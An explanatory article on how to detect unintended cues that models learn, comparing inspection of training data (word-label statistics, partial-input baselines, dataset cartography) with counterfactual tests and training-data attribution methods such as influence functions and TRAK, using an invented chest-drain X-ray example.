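# Inspecting training data versus inspecting model internals to find unintended learned cues

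## Unintended cues and what it takes to show that a model relies on one

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and it can do well on them for reasons its makers never had in mind. An *unintended cue*, also called a shortcut or a spurious cue, is a property of the input or output that a model uses although its makers did not mean it to. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image models that recognise cows on grassland but fail on a cow at the beach, because they relied heavily on the grass. It also recounts an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, even though rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

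The two main places to look for such a cue are the model's training data and reward signals, and the computation inside the trained model.

### Basic terms

A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. A *training label* is the answer the model should learn to give for a training example. The models discussed here are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers called *weights*. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers for an input. The *loss* measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, and the *gradient* gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeats two steps, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the forward pass and the backward pass. The forward pass computes predictions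 and their loss on a batch of examples, and the backward pass adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Training keeps an adjustment that lowers the loss, whether it makes the network more sensitive to lungs or to plastic tubing in the image.

Language models go through further training after they have learned to predict text from a very large collection. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. *Preference data* are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. A *reward model* learns from preference data to score responses. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces a response and receives a reward for it, and its weights shift so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. An appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in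 which the reward model's score serves as the reward. A cue that happens to raise the score can therefore end up in the language model's behaviour too.

### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

"The classifier has a chest-drain problem" can be a claim about the data or about the model. The claim about the data is that a property A is correlated with a label Y, so that P(Y | A), the share of examples with label Y among those that have A, differs from P(Y), the share among all examples. The claim about the model is that its output changes when someone changes A and keeps all else fixed. Only the claim about the model is a claim of *reliance*, because the correlation exists in the data before any model is trained.

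The following numbers are invented. A hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 400 show a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube, the chest drain, through the chest wall to let the trapped air out, so many images show the treatment along with the disease. (The cue itself is real: *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced an earlier result about drains on a public X-ray collection.)

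| | Drain visible | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| No collapse | 30 | 570 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Of the 350 images with a drain, 320 (91%) show a collapse, against a base rate of 40%. A rule that ignores the lungs and answers "collapse" whenever it detects a drain is right on the 320 images with both and the 570 with neither, or 890 in total. A second classifier that looks only at the lungs and errs on 11% of the images in each cell of the table is also right on 890. The two have the same training data and the same score, but the first cannot detect a collapse in a patient who has not been treated yet, because there is no drain in the image.

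More test images from the same hospital would not help, since they would contain the same correlation. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned their locations.

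Nor does it help to compare the model's answers on images with and without drains, though this is a tempting shortcut for the investigator. The lung-reading classifier would answer "collapse" on about 82% of the images with a drain and about 21% of those without, a gap of some 60 percentage points for a cue it does not use at all. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, make the same point about reward models. Write R for the reward, X for the prompt, and W = 1 when a response has some attribute, such as a cheerful tone. The easy comparison is

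E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0],

which averages over different responses that may differ in many other ways. The effect of the attribute is

E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same response with and without it. A model can show a large difference on the first measure and none on the second.

For the X-rays, the second measure involves removing the drain from each of the 350 images that have one and running the classifier again. A classifier that follows the drain rule changes its answer on all 350, while one that reads the lungs changes none. This is a *counterfactual test*, which measures how much a model's output changes when a suspected cue is added, removed or altered.

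If somebody has marked which images contain drains, scoring the 80 undrained collapses separately helps to show which cue a model uses. The drain rule misses all 80, while the lung reader finds about 71. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a stratified evaluation and distinguish it from a contrastive one, which modifies individual inputs and corresponds to the counterfactual test. Stratified evaluation needs no image editing, but the 80 patients may differ from the other 320 in more than the drain. For example, their collapses may be smaller and harder to see, in which case even a model that reads the lung would do badly on them.

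### Which correlations a model picks up

Models do not come to rely on every correlation in their training data, so an inventory of the data is not enough to show which cues a model uses. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared correlation and reliance directly in text classifiers that decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. A language model looked through training examples and proposed surface patterns in the form of small executable tests. Statistical filtering cut the 625 proposals to ten that each reliably occurred with one of the three labels. A language model then edited each pattern out of sentence pairs while trying to keep the correct answer the same, and the researchers measured how far this lowered the predicted probability of the associated label. They tested two classifiers trained on the same data, and found that BERT relied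 on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six.

BERT and RoBERTa differed most clearly on pairs with a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about five times as high with this pattern as without it. Over 78 edited pairs, BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell clearly (p = 0.0025), while RoBERTa's showed no detectable change (p = 0.91). Both models had learned from the same data, so the data could not explain this difference.

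Ravuru and Srivastava draw a stronger lesson from another pattern, which had the highest odds ratio (10.01) but failed the test on both models. The evidence for this lesson is weak, because only 27 edited pairs were available and the average drop they report, 7.4 percentage points, is about as large as the drops for patterns that passed. With more pairs, the pattern might well have passed too.

Whether a network relies on a cue depends partly on how easily it can extract that cue from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets with two features and separately varied how well each predicted the label and how easy it was to extract. The intended feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. When the other feature was less accurate but much stronger in the input, networks with a nonlinear hidden layer could still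 rely on it too much, while linear models largely avoided the problem. Deeper networks were more prone to it. In an image version, the colours of a circle and a square each helped predict the label, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On an X-ray, a drain is a crisp bright line and the edge of a collapsed lung can be very faint, so a network might rely on the drain even where the lung is the better evidence.

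The cues a model learns also depend partly on chance. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. They found such procedures in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. Changing only the random seed, the number that sets arbitrary choices such as the starting weights, produced models with the same score but different shortcuts. Finding no shortcut in one trained model therefore does not guarantee that another model trained the same way has none.

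### What each kind of inspection needs

The auditing literature sorts methods by the access they require. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and observe outputs, from white-box access, which adds weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. It classes training data and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having its weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part.

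By contrast, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, count training data as part of white-box access, though they add that an investigator may hold the weights without the data. It is better here to treat access to the data and access to the model separately, since someone may be able to read a dataset without ever seeing the model, or download a model whose training data are secret.

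| Inspection | What it needs | What it can return |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and counting the training data | The data | A candidate cue |
| Tracing a behaviour back to training examples | Usually data and weights | The examples that taught it |
| Examining activations and weights | The weights | A candidate cue that the network represents |
| Counterfactual test | Queries, and a way to edit the input | Evidence that the model uses the cue |

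A network that "represents" drains, as in the third row, may compute a signal that distinguishes images with drains from images without them, yet not use that signal when deciding about the lung. Finding the signal in the activations, like finding the correlation in the data, shows that reliance is possible but not that the output depends on the signal. Some methods go further and experiment on the model by altering the activations directly, but researchers must then establish separately whether the altered activations correspond to a drain and to nothing else.

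The counterfactual test can check the findings of both approaches because it measures reliance directly, whether the suspicion came from the training data or the model's internals. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used it this way in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They deliberately added cues to training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of all children below puberty. To confirm that the resulting models relied on the tag, they took untagged images that the model did not assign to the tagged category, added the tag, and measured how often the model switched to that category. They treated a model as reliant if the rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every cue and category. They then tested whether various explanation methods could find the cue.

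Adding a cue and removing it can give different answers. Suppose a third X-ray classifier detects collapsed lungs perfectly but also answers "collapse" whenever it detects a drain. Removing the drains changes its answer on only 30 of the 350 images, because the lung is collapsed in the other 320. Adding a drain to the 570 images of healthy, undrained chests changes its answer on all of them. Someone who tested only by removal, and mostly on sick patients, would miss nearly all of the problem.

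### Where the counterfactual test runs out

Showing that a model relies on a cue requires, by definition, changing the cue with all else fixed, and real edits rarely do that. Reber and colleagues tested a reward model on film reviews. In the reviews that began with a vowel, they put typos into 30% of the words. They then had a language model rewrite these reviews to begin with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 because the rewriter had also corrected the spelling without being asked. Comparing only those two scores would wrongly suggest that the reward model penalizes opening with a vowel. Their remedy is to rewrite the first rewrite so that it begins with a vowel again, and then compare the two rewrites. Both have clean spelling and score −5.6, so the apparent effect disappears. The correction works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and add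 to the score independently of the attribute under test.

Images raise the same difficulty, and it is harder to check. Stammel et al. (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use a generative model that encodes a chest X-ray, switches one recorded attribute, such as the type of scanner, and decodes the image from the same underlying code, aiming to leave the patient's anatomy unchanged. *PRISM* (2025) comes close to the invented case by using an image generator to remove medical devices from chest X-rays on a text instruction. A classifier for such devices still detected them afterwards, and *PRISM* gives as the likely reason that devices and fluid around the lung often occur together in the data. That explanation holds only if the generator removed every trace of the device.

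An edit that preserves the right answer also limits what a negative result can show. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed strongly negative or positive words from film reviews, a sentiment classifier's output hardly changed, and none of the 13 word patterns they could test counted as used by the classifier. But the edited reviews had to remain just as negative or positive as before, so other wording still conveyed the sentiment.

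Above all, someone has to think of the cue before they can test for it, for example by removing drains from X-rays. A slight blur in the background or a habit of phrasing may never occur to anyone. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation methods could reveal cues that users did not already suspect. They tried heatmaps over the image, scores for human-named concepts, and rankings of the most influential training images, so their comparison covered both the model's internals and its training data. None of these methods conclusively exposed a cue the user did not already know about. In a study with 200 participants, people without a prior hint could not identify the defective models with any of the methods. Among those given a hint, only the concept scores helped, and only for cues visible in the image.

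## Finding cues in labelled data by counting and by watching training

Someone who has a labelled dataset but no trained model can still look for parts of the input that reveal the label. Much of this work developed around natural language inference, the sentence-pair task that BERT and RoBERTa performed in the previous section. In the two largest early datasets for the task, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read one sentence (the premise) and wrote a second sentence (the hypothesis) for each label: entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction and neutral (neither). Their writing habits left *annotation artifacts*, patterns that correlate with the labels.

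### Leaving out part of the input

A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier trained on inputs with an essential part missing. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should depend on the premise, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) with fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and two-word sequences. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples, where the most common label accounts for 34.3%. On the two MultiNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, where the most common label accounts for about 35%.

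Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on only the hypothesis sentences from ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, scoring 69.0% on SNLI, and simply predicted that label on the other four. On SPR it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published system that read both sentences (80.6%).

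A high score shows that the hypotheses contain information about the label, but not what that information is, so Poliak and colleagues had to look for it by hand. They read 200 hypotheses from FN+, a dataset built by swapping words for supposed paraphrases, and found that 78 of the 100 true entailments were grammatical, against 29 of the 100 others, so bad grammar probably gave away the label. Hypotheses in SPR state, for example, that some participant in an event was sentient, and anyone can guess that this is true of "experts" and false of "the campaign" without reading the premise. Whether such knowledge about the world counts as an unintended cue depends on what the dataset is for.

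A low score is also hard to interpret, since a weak classifier may miss a subtle cue. Researchers still use the method with stronger models. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) feeds the hypothesis to ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

To see how far full systems depended on these giveaways, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into examples that fastText got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"). The best of three strong systems of the time scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on annotation artifacts. The gap is suggestive, but the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. FastText scores zero on the hard part by construction, so a system that scores 72.7% there must use much more than the cues fastText found.

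### Counting words and labels

Counting can put a name to the cue. Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by *pointwise mutual information*, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The top words for contradiction included "nobody", "no", "sleeping" and "cat". Workers could contradict almost any activity in a premise by saying that the person was sleeping. Many SNLI premises are captions of photographs of dogs, which workers could contradict by changing the dog to a cat. For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", and for neutral they added details like "tall" or "sad" that the premise did not specify. Length also helped predict the label, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

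Some of the patterns probably came from the instructions. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as a sample neutral hypothesis. These examples contained two of the top entailment words and the kind of purpose clause typical of neutral hypotheses. An investigator could have suspected these cues from the guidelines alone.

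Removing such a cue is harder than finding it. If someone deletes every contradiction whose hypothesis contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a new cue that the label is not contradiction.

PMI has a practical weakness with rare words, because a word that occurs once always has a perfect association with some label. Earlier studies dealt with this through arbitrary minimum counts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, used a standard test for a proportion instead:

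z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p0 is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is one third for SNLI's three balanced labels. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, and it shrinks as n grows. A hypothetical word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has a z of 3.2. Another that occurs 10,000 times, 37% of them in contradictions, has a z of 7.8. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words and corrected for testing that many, which puts their threshold at about 5. Only the second word would pass, although PMI would rank the first far higher.

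This test revealed many more artifacts in SNLI than PMI suggests. The words most strongly associated with the neutral label were "for" and "to", which hardly anyone would pick out by reading the examples.

They also worked out why larger datasets show more artifacts. Suppose there are two labels and a word that should be uninformative. Whenever an annotator thinks of an example that pairs the word with the "wrong" label, they discard it with probability r and think of another. The share of the word's occurrences with the favoured label then approaches 1/(2 − r), which is 52.6% instead of 50% when r = 0.1. With 1,000 occurrences, z is about 1.7, which could easily be chance, but with 10,000 it is about 5.3. Collecting more examples from the same people doesn't change the bias, but makes it easier to detect and presumably easier for a model to learn.

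### The same test on the chest drains

For the drains in the invented X-ray collection, p̂ = 320/350 = 0.914, p0 = 0.4 (the base rate of collapsed lungs) and n = 350, so

z = (0.914 − 0.4) / √(0.4 × 0.6 / 350) = 0.514 / 0.0262 ≈ 19.6.

Chance is no explanation for a value this large. It is no evidence of reliance, though, because no classifier enters into the formula.

A second difficulty, which matters more for images than for text, is that the statistic cannot distinguish signs of the disease from unintended cues such as the drain. If someone had also marked the visible edge of the collapsed lung, and this mark appeared on all 400 diseased images and no others, its z would be 24.5, higher than the drain's. Gardner and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no single feature should carry any information about the label, which makes every such correlation spurious. They call a task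 that fits this assumption a *competency problem*. They defend the assumption for language because even "amazing" can occur in a negative review, and a competent reader would not judge from the word alone, though they grant that the word may be legitimately correlated with praise in real reviews. The assumption fails for chest X-rays, so someone with medical knowledge has to sort the listed features into signs of disease and unintended cues.

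Gardner and colleagues checked whether trained models had absorbed the word artifacts. They gave models one-word inputs and compared the average probability of a label for the 50 words with the highest z for that label and the 50 with the lowest. For a model trained on SNLI, the average was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a different model trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. They used one-word inputs because swapping words inside real sentences would mostly produce nonsense, and they concede that a model may treat a word differently in context. The comparison is also between different words, so it falls short of the counterfactual test.

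### Watching which examples are easy to learn

Counting requires a list of things to count. *Dataset cartography* does without one by recording how a model's predictions develop during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, trained a classifier for several *epochs*, or complete passes through the data, and after each one noted the probability it gave to the true label of every training example. Three numbers summarise the record for an example i over E epochs:

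- confidence, the mean probability of the true label: μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)
- variability, the standard deviation of that probability: σᵢ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)²]
- correctness, the share of epochs in which the model's top answer was the true label.

If an example's true label gets probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 over five epochs, its confidence is 0.96 and its variability is 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, confidence is 0.52 and variability is 0.21. The first example is *easy to learn*, like most examples in the four mapped datasets. The second is *ambiguous*, meaning that its variability is high. Examples with low confidence and low variability, which the model gets wrong throughout training, are *hard to learn*.

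They then trained new models, each on one third of the data. The results below are for WinoGrande, in which the model fills a blank in a sentence with one of two options. The last column gives accuracy on WSC, a similar test made independently.

| Training examples | WinoGrande accuracy | WSC accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
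| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

A model trained on the ambiguous third nearly matched one trained on the full dataset on WinoGrande and slightly beat it on the outside test. The pattern was similar for question answering, where accuracy on an adversarial test rose from 81.7% to 83.9%. Easy examples still helped, though. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande performed at chance, but replacing a tenth of that subset with easy examples was enough for it to learn.

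Examples with an unintended cue can be easy to learn because a model can pick up a cue early if it is simple to extract and usually right. The model can then keep applying the cue, giving the labels of examples that fit it a high probability in nearly every epoch. The training results are compatible with this explanation, but they would also occur if easy examples were merely repetitive. Gardner and colleagues found more direct evidence by running their z test on SNLI's ambiguous examples, after balancing the labels, and on a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words exceeded the threshold among the ambiguous examples, with reductions in both weak and strong correlations.

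The map still does not show which cue the network learned. Suppose a network learns the drain rule from the invented X-rays. The 320 collapses with a drain would be easy for it, but large collapses would also be easy for a network that relies on the appearance of the lungs. The investigator gets a ranking of images and has to notice what the top ones have in common.

At the other end of the ranking, images that contradict the drain rule (the 80 undrained collapses and the 30 healthy lungs with a drain) would get low confidence, as mislabelled examples do. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained, and the flipped examples moved towards low confidence. They then built a simple detector on the confidence score and checked a sample of the examples it flagged in the original data. Of these, 67% from WinoGrande and 76% from SNLI were wrongly labelled or ambiguous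 to a human reader. The map is therefore useful for cleaning data, but deleting all the low-confidence X-rays would also remove the images that could teach a network not to rely on the drain.

Cartography is partly an inspection of the model, because its coordinates come from a training run. The coordinates were fairly stable when only the random seed changed (correlations of 0.75 or more on WinoGrande), but an example can move to a different region when the architecture changes. The coordinates also don't measure how much an example contributed to a particular prediction, which influence functions try to estimate.

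### Listing candidates and testing them on a model

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's system from the previous section, combines counting with a test of whether a model relies on a cue. In the first stage, a language model reads batches of training examples with their labels removed and proposes patterns, which replace the list of single words. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input, such as a check for whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. A second language model checks whether the code matches its description, and if it doesn't, the first model rewrites the code.

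The code then runs on a label-balanced sample of 5,000 examples, split into two parts. A pattern must correlate with a label in the first part and again in the second, which filters out chance correlations. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the procedure to MultiNLI and to CivilComments, a collection of online comments marked as toxic or not.

| Stage | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns proposed | 625 | 1,695 |
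| Left after removing duplicate descriptions | 395 | 506 |
| Left after checking the code | 301 | 418 |
| Left after merging patterns that pick out the same examples | 172 | 223 |
| Selected by the statistical stage | 10 | 10 |
| Passed screening on BERT / RoBERTa | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| Confirmed by editing on BERT / RoBERTa | 9 / 6 | 10 / 10 |

The selection keeps only the ten highest-scoring patterns, so some of the other 162 for MultiNLI may well be cues that a model uses. The ten include familiar cues such as negation in the hypothesis for contradiction and shared words for entailment. The largest effect on MultiNLI came from the hypothesis having more than two words in common with the premise. Editing this pattern away lowered the probability of "entailment" by about 15 percentage points, even though the pattern looks weak in the data. It occurs in 88.5% of entailed pairs, but only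 39% of the pairs that have it are entailed, little more than the base rate of one third.

The screening stage takes examples where the pattern is present but its associated label is wrong, and checks whether the model gives that label more often than when the pattern is absent. All ten MultiNLI patterns passed on both models, including those that the edits later failed to confirm. The screened examples could contain other properties that led the model to give the same label.

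On CivilComments, the richer patterns were clearly more useful than single words. The ten single words with the highest PMI were all insults. UNMASK's patterns included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation, and covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked in the dataset, missing only male and female. A list of insults would not reveal that a toxicity classifier had learned to react to the mention of a group, which its makers would not want.

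In an audit of 100 accepted edits, six did not preserve the correct label. When several patterns occurred in one text, the editor removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper bound on the effect of any one pattern. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed patterns one at a time on CivilComments, interjections no longer had a detectable effect on BERT. The search is also limited to patterns that a short line of code can detect in text, which excludes topic and style. There is no comparable one-line test for a drain in an X-ray.

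### Which cue a model learns from the same data

UNMASK needs the trained model for its last step, but one can sometimes predict the result from the data alone. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the unintended cue carries information that the rest of the input lacks. Their example is the ink that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. A doctor's suspicion may rest on things the photograph does not show, so the most accurate classifier on that dataset has to use the ink. When the intended feature is sufficient by itself and the cue only duplicates it, a model can be equally accurate using either, so accuracy does not determine which one it learns.

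*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested whether networks still favour one property when two predict the label equally well, using artificial images in which each property predicted it perfectly. After training, colour was always much easier to read out of the network's activations than shape, and shape was always much easier to read out than texture. The other property in the pair sometimes became harder to read out than it had been before training. Untrained networks showed the same order, so the difference seems to come at least partly from the architecture. The experiments did not measure whether the networks used the property that was easier to read out.

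The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule costs L bits to write down, plus D extra bits per example for predicting less well than the best possible rule, so its total cost for N examples is

L + N × D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1 per example. The two totals are equal at N = 900/0.2 = 4,500 examples. The shape rule has the smaller total only when there are more examples than that.

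More data therefore helps against a crude shortcut, but the same formula predicts that it can also lead a network to adopt a complicated one. Marty and colleagues built a digit-recognition task with the digit's shape as the intended feature, colour as a simple cue, and small watermarks as a cue that was highly predictive but required memorising many patterns. Their theory predicts that a large enough dataset makes the watermarks worth memorising, so a network that had relied on shape switches to them. They report that trained networks moved between features as predicted. L depends on the learning algorithm as well as the rule, so the dataset alone does not determine the crossover points.

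Chance can determine whether a model relies on an unintended cue, even when the data, architecture and learning algorithm are fixed. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, starting from the same pretrained weights and varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifying layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MultiNLI examples. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the words are the same but the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some models always treated the shared words as proof of entailment, while others had learned at least something about who did what to whom.

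D'Amour and colleagues found a similar spread for a social stereotype. They trained 100 BERT models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, varying the random seed in pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

McCoy and colleagues' 100 models were all trained on MultiNLI, so no count over that dataset could have separated the models that used syntax from those that relied on shared words. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that separated the two groups by their weights, which lay in different basins of the loss (regions of low loss with higher loss in between).

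## Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Word counts and cartography describe a dataset as a whole. *Training data attribution* instead takes a single behaviour of a trained model, such as answering "collapse" for a particular X-ray, and estimates how much each training example contributed to it. An example's contribution usually means how the behaviour would change if the model had been trained without that example.

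One way to measure how a training example affects a prediction is to delete the example, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Doing this for each of the 1,000 invented X-rays would take 1,000 more training runs, and the comparisons would be noisy because changing the random seed also changes the model. *Influence functions* estimate the effect without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017.

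### The influence function

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from how the trained weights would respond if one example counted slightly more. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the weights are θ. Training on N examples looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

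∇J(θ) + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0.

As ε grows, θ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The weights therefore move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The investigator wants to know about some behaviour φ, for example the log-probability of "collapse" on one test image. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

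I(z, φ) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The last factor, ∇L(z), points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, and the minus sign reverses it because training lowers the loss. The matrix H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the trained weights. Multiplying by its inverse makes the weights shift more in directions where the loss curves gently and less where it curves sharply. The factor ∇φᵀ converts this shift into a change in the behaviour. Each example has weight 1/N in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/N, and the estimated change is −I(z, φ)/N.

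The calculation fits on a few lines for the model y = θx with the points (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 4) and the squared loss (θx − y)². The best θ is 2, the mean of the three y values. Take φ to be θ itself, so that ∇φ = 1, and remove the third point:

- its gradient is 2(θ − 4) = −4
- H is 2, because every point contributes a second derivative of 2
- I = −(1/2)(−4) = 2
- the estimated shift is −2/3, or about −0.67.

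Without the third point, the best θ is 1, so the true shift is −1. The estimate has the right sign but is a third too small because it uses the curvature of all three points, and deleting one removes a third of that curvature. Dividing −0.67 by the remaining two thirds gives −1. If there were 1,000 points with x = 1, deleting one would remove only a thousandth of the curvature, and the error would be negligible.

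Neural networks cause more serious trouble because many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum. H may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI, where G is an approximation to the Hessian with no negative curvature and λ is a small positive number that guarantees an inverse. The result estimates how the finished network would change if someone adjusted it to fit z better while keeping its weights and outputs close to their present values, which is narrower than the effect of retraining.

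A network trained without the X-rays that show chest drains might learn to read the lungs instead of relying on the drain, an unintended cue. That would be a different rule rather than a small adjustment of the old one, and Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of this kind.

### What the main methods approximate

To build a *datamodel*, the investigator trains many models on random subsets of the data, records φ for each, and fits a linear regression that predicts φ from which examples are in the subset. Each example's coefficient is its score. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats datamodels as the standard for methods that use less compute to match, but notes that good coefficients can require tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

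*TracIn* follows the actual training run. A training step on z with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L(z), which changes the loss on a test example by approximately −η∇L(test)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these contributions over saved checkpoints. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a page in the documentation for the Quanda software library, describes it as tracking how training points contribute to the reduction in loss. The method needs no Hessian, but it ignores how later training steps might amplify or undo an earlier one. It also does not directly estimate what would have happened without z.

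*TRAK* replaces the network with a simpler model that behaves similarly near the trained weights. It treats φ as a linear function of the weights, which turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients. Random projection compresses each gradient, which may have millions of entries, into a much shorter list. A standard formula for logistic regression then gives the scores. TRAK averages them over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then sets the smallest to zero. The full formula contains a correction like the one that turned −0.67 into −1, but Park and colleagues drop it because it made little difference. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from the rest, while too much compression can destroy that separation.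 Its proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, whereas many modern networks have more.

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models using *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC treats layers as independent and approximates each layer's part using two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature along each direction derived from these matrices. For the layer above, it needs to store about three million numbers.

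Once the curvature is handled, computing the gradients of the training text takes the most compute. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues either preselected 10,000 passages that shared words with the text under study, or scanned at least 10 million passages for many queries at once. They studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, and calculated influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the weights. *Usable XAI* (2024) later ran the method on open models with up to 13 billion weights, but with a corpus of only 5,183 scientific abstracts.

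| Method | Models to train | Other main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | Tens of thousands or more | One regression per test example |
| TracIn | None, if checkpoints exist | Gradients of all training examples at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | A handful to about 100 | Compressed gradients of all training examples for each model |
| EK-FAC | None | Fitting the curvature once, then gradients of all candidate examples |
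| MAGIC | One | Three to five times the cost of training for each test example |

The last row is a newer method, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which computes the influence function exactly by applying the chain rule backwards through every step of the training run. The training procedure must respond smoothly to small changes in each example's weight, so standard procedures often need to be modified first.

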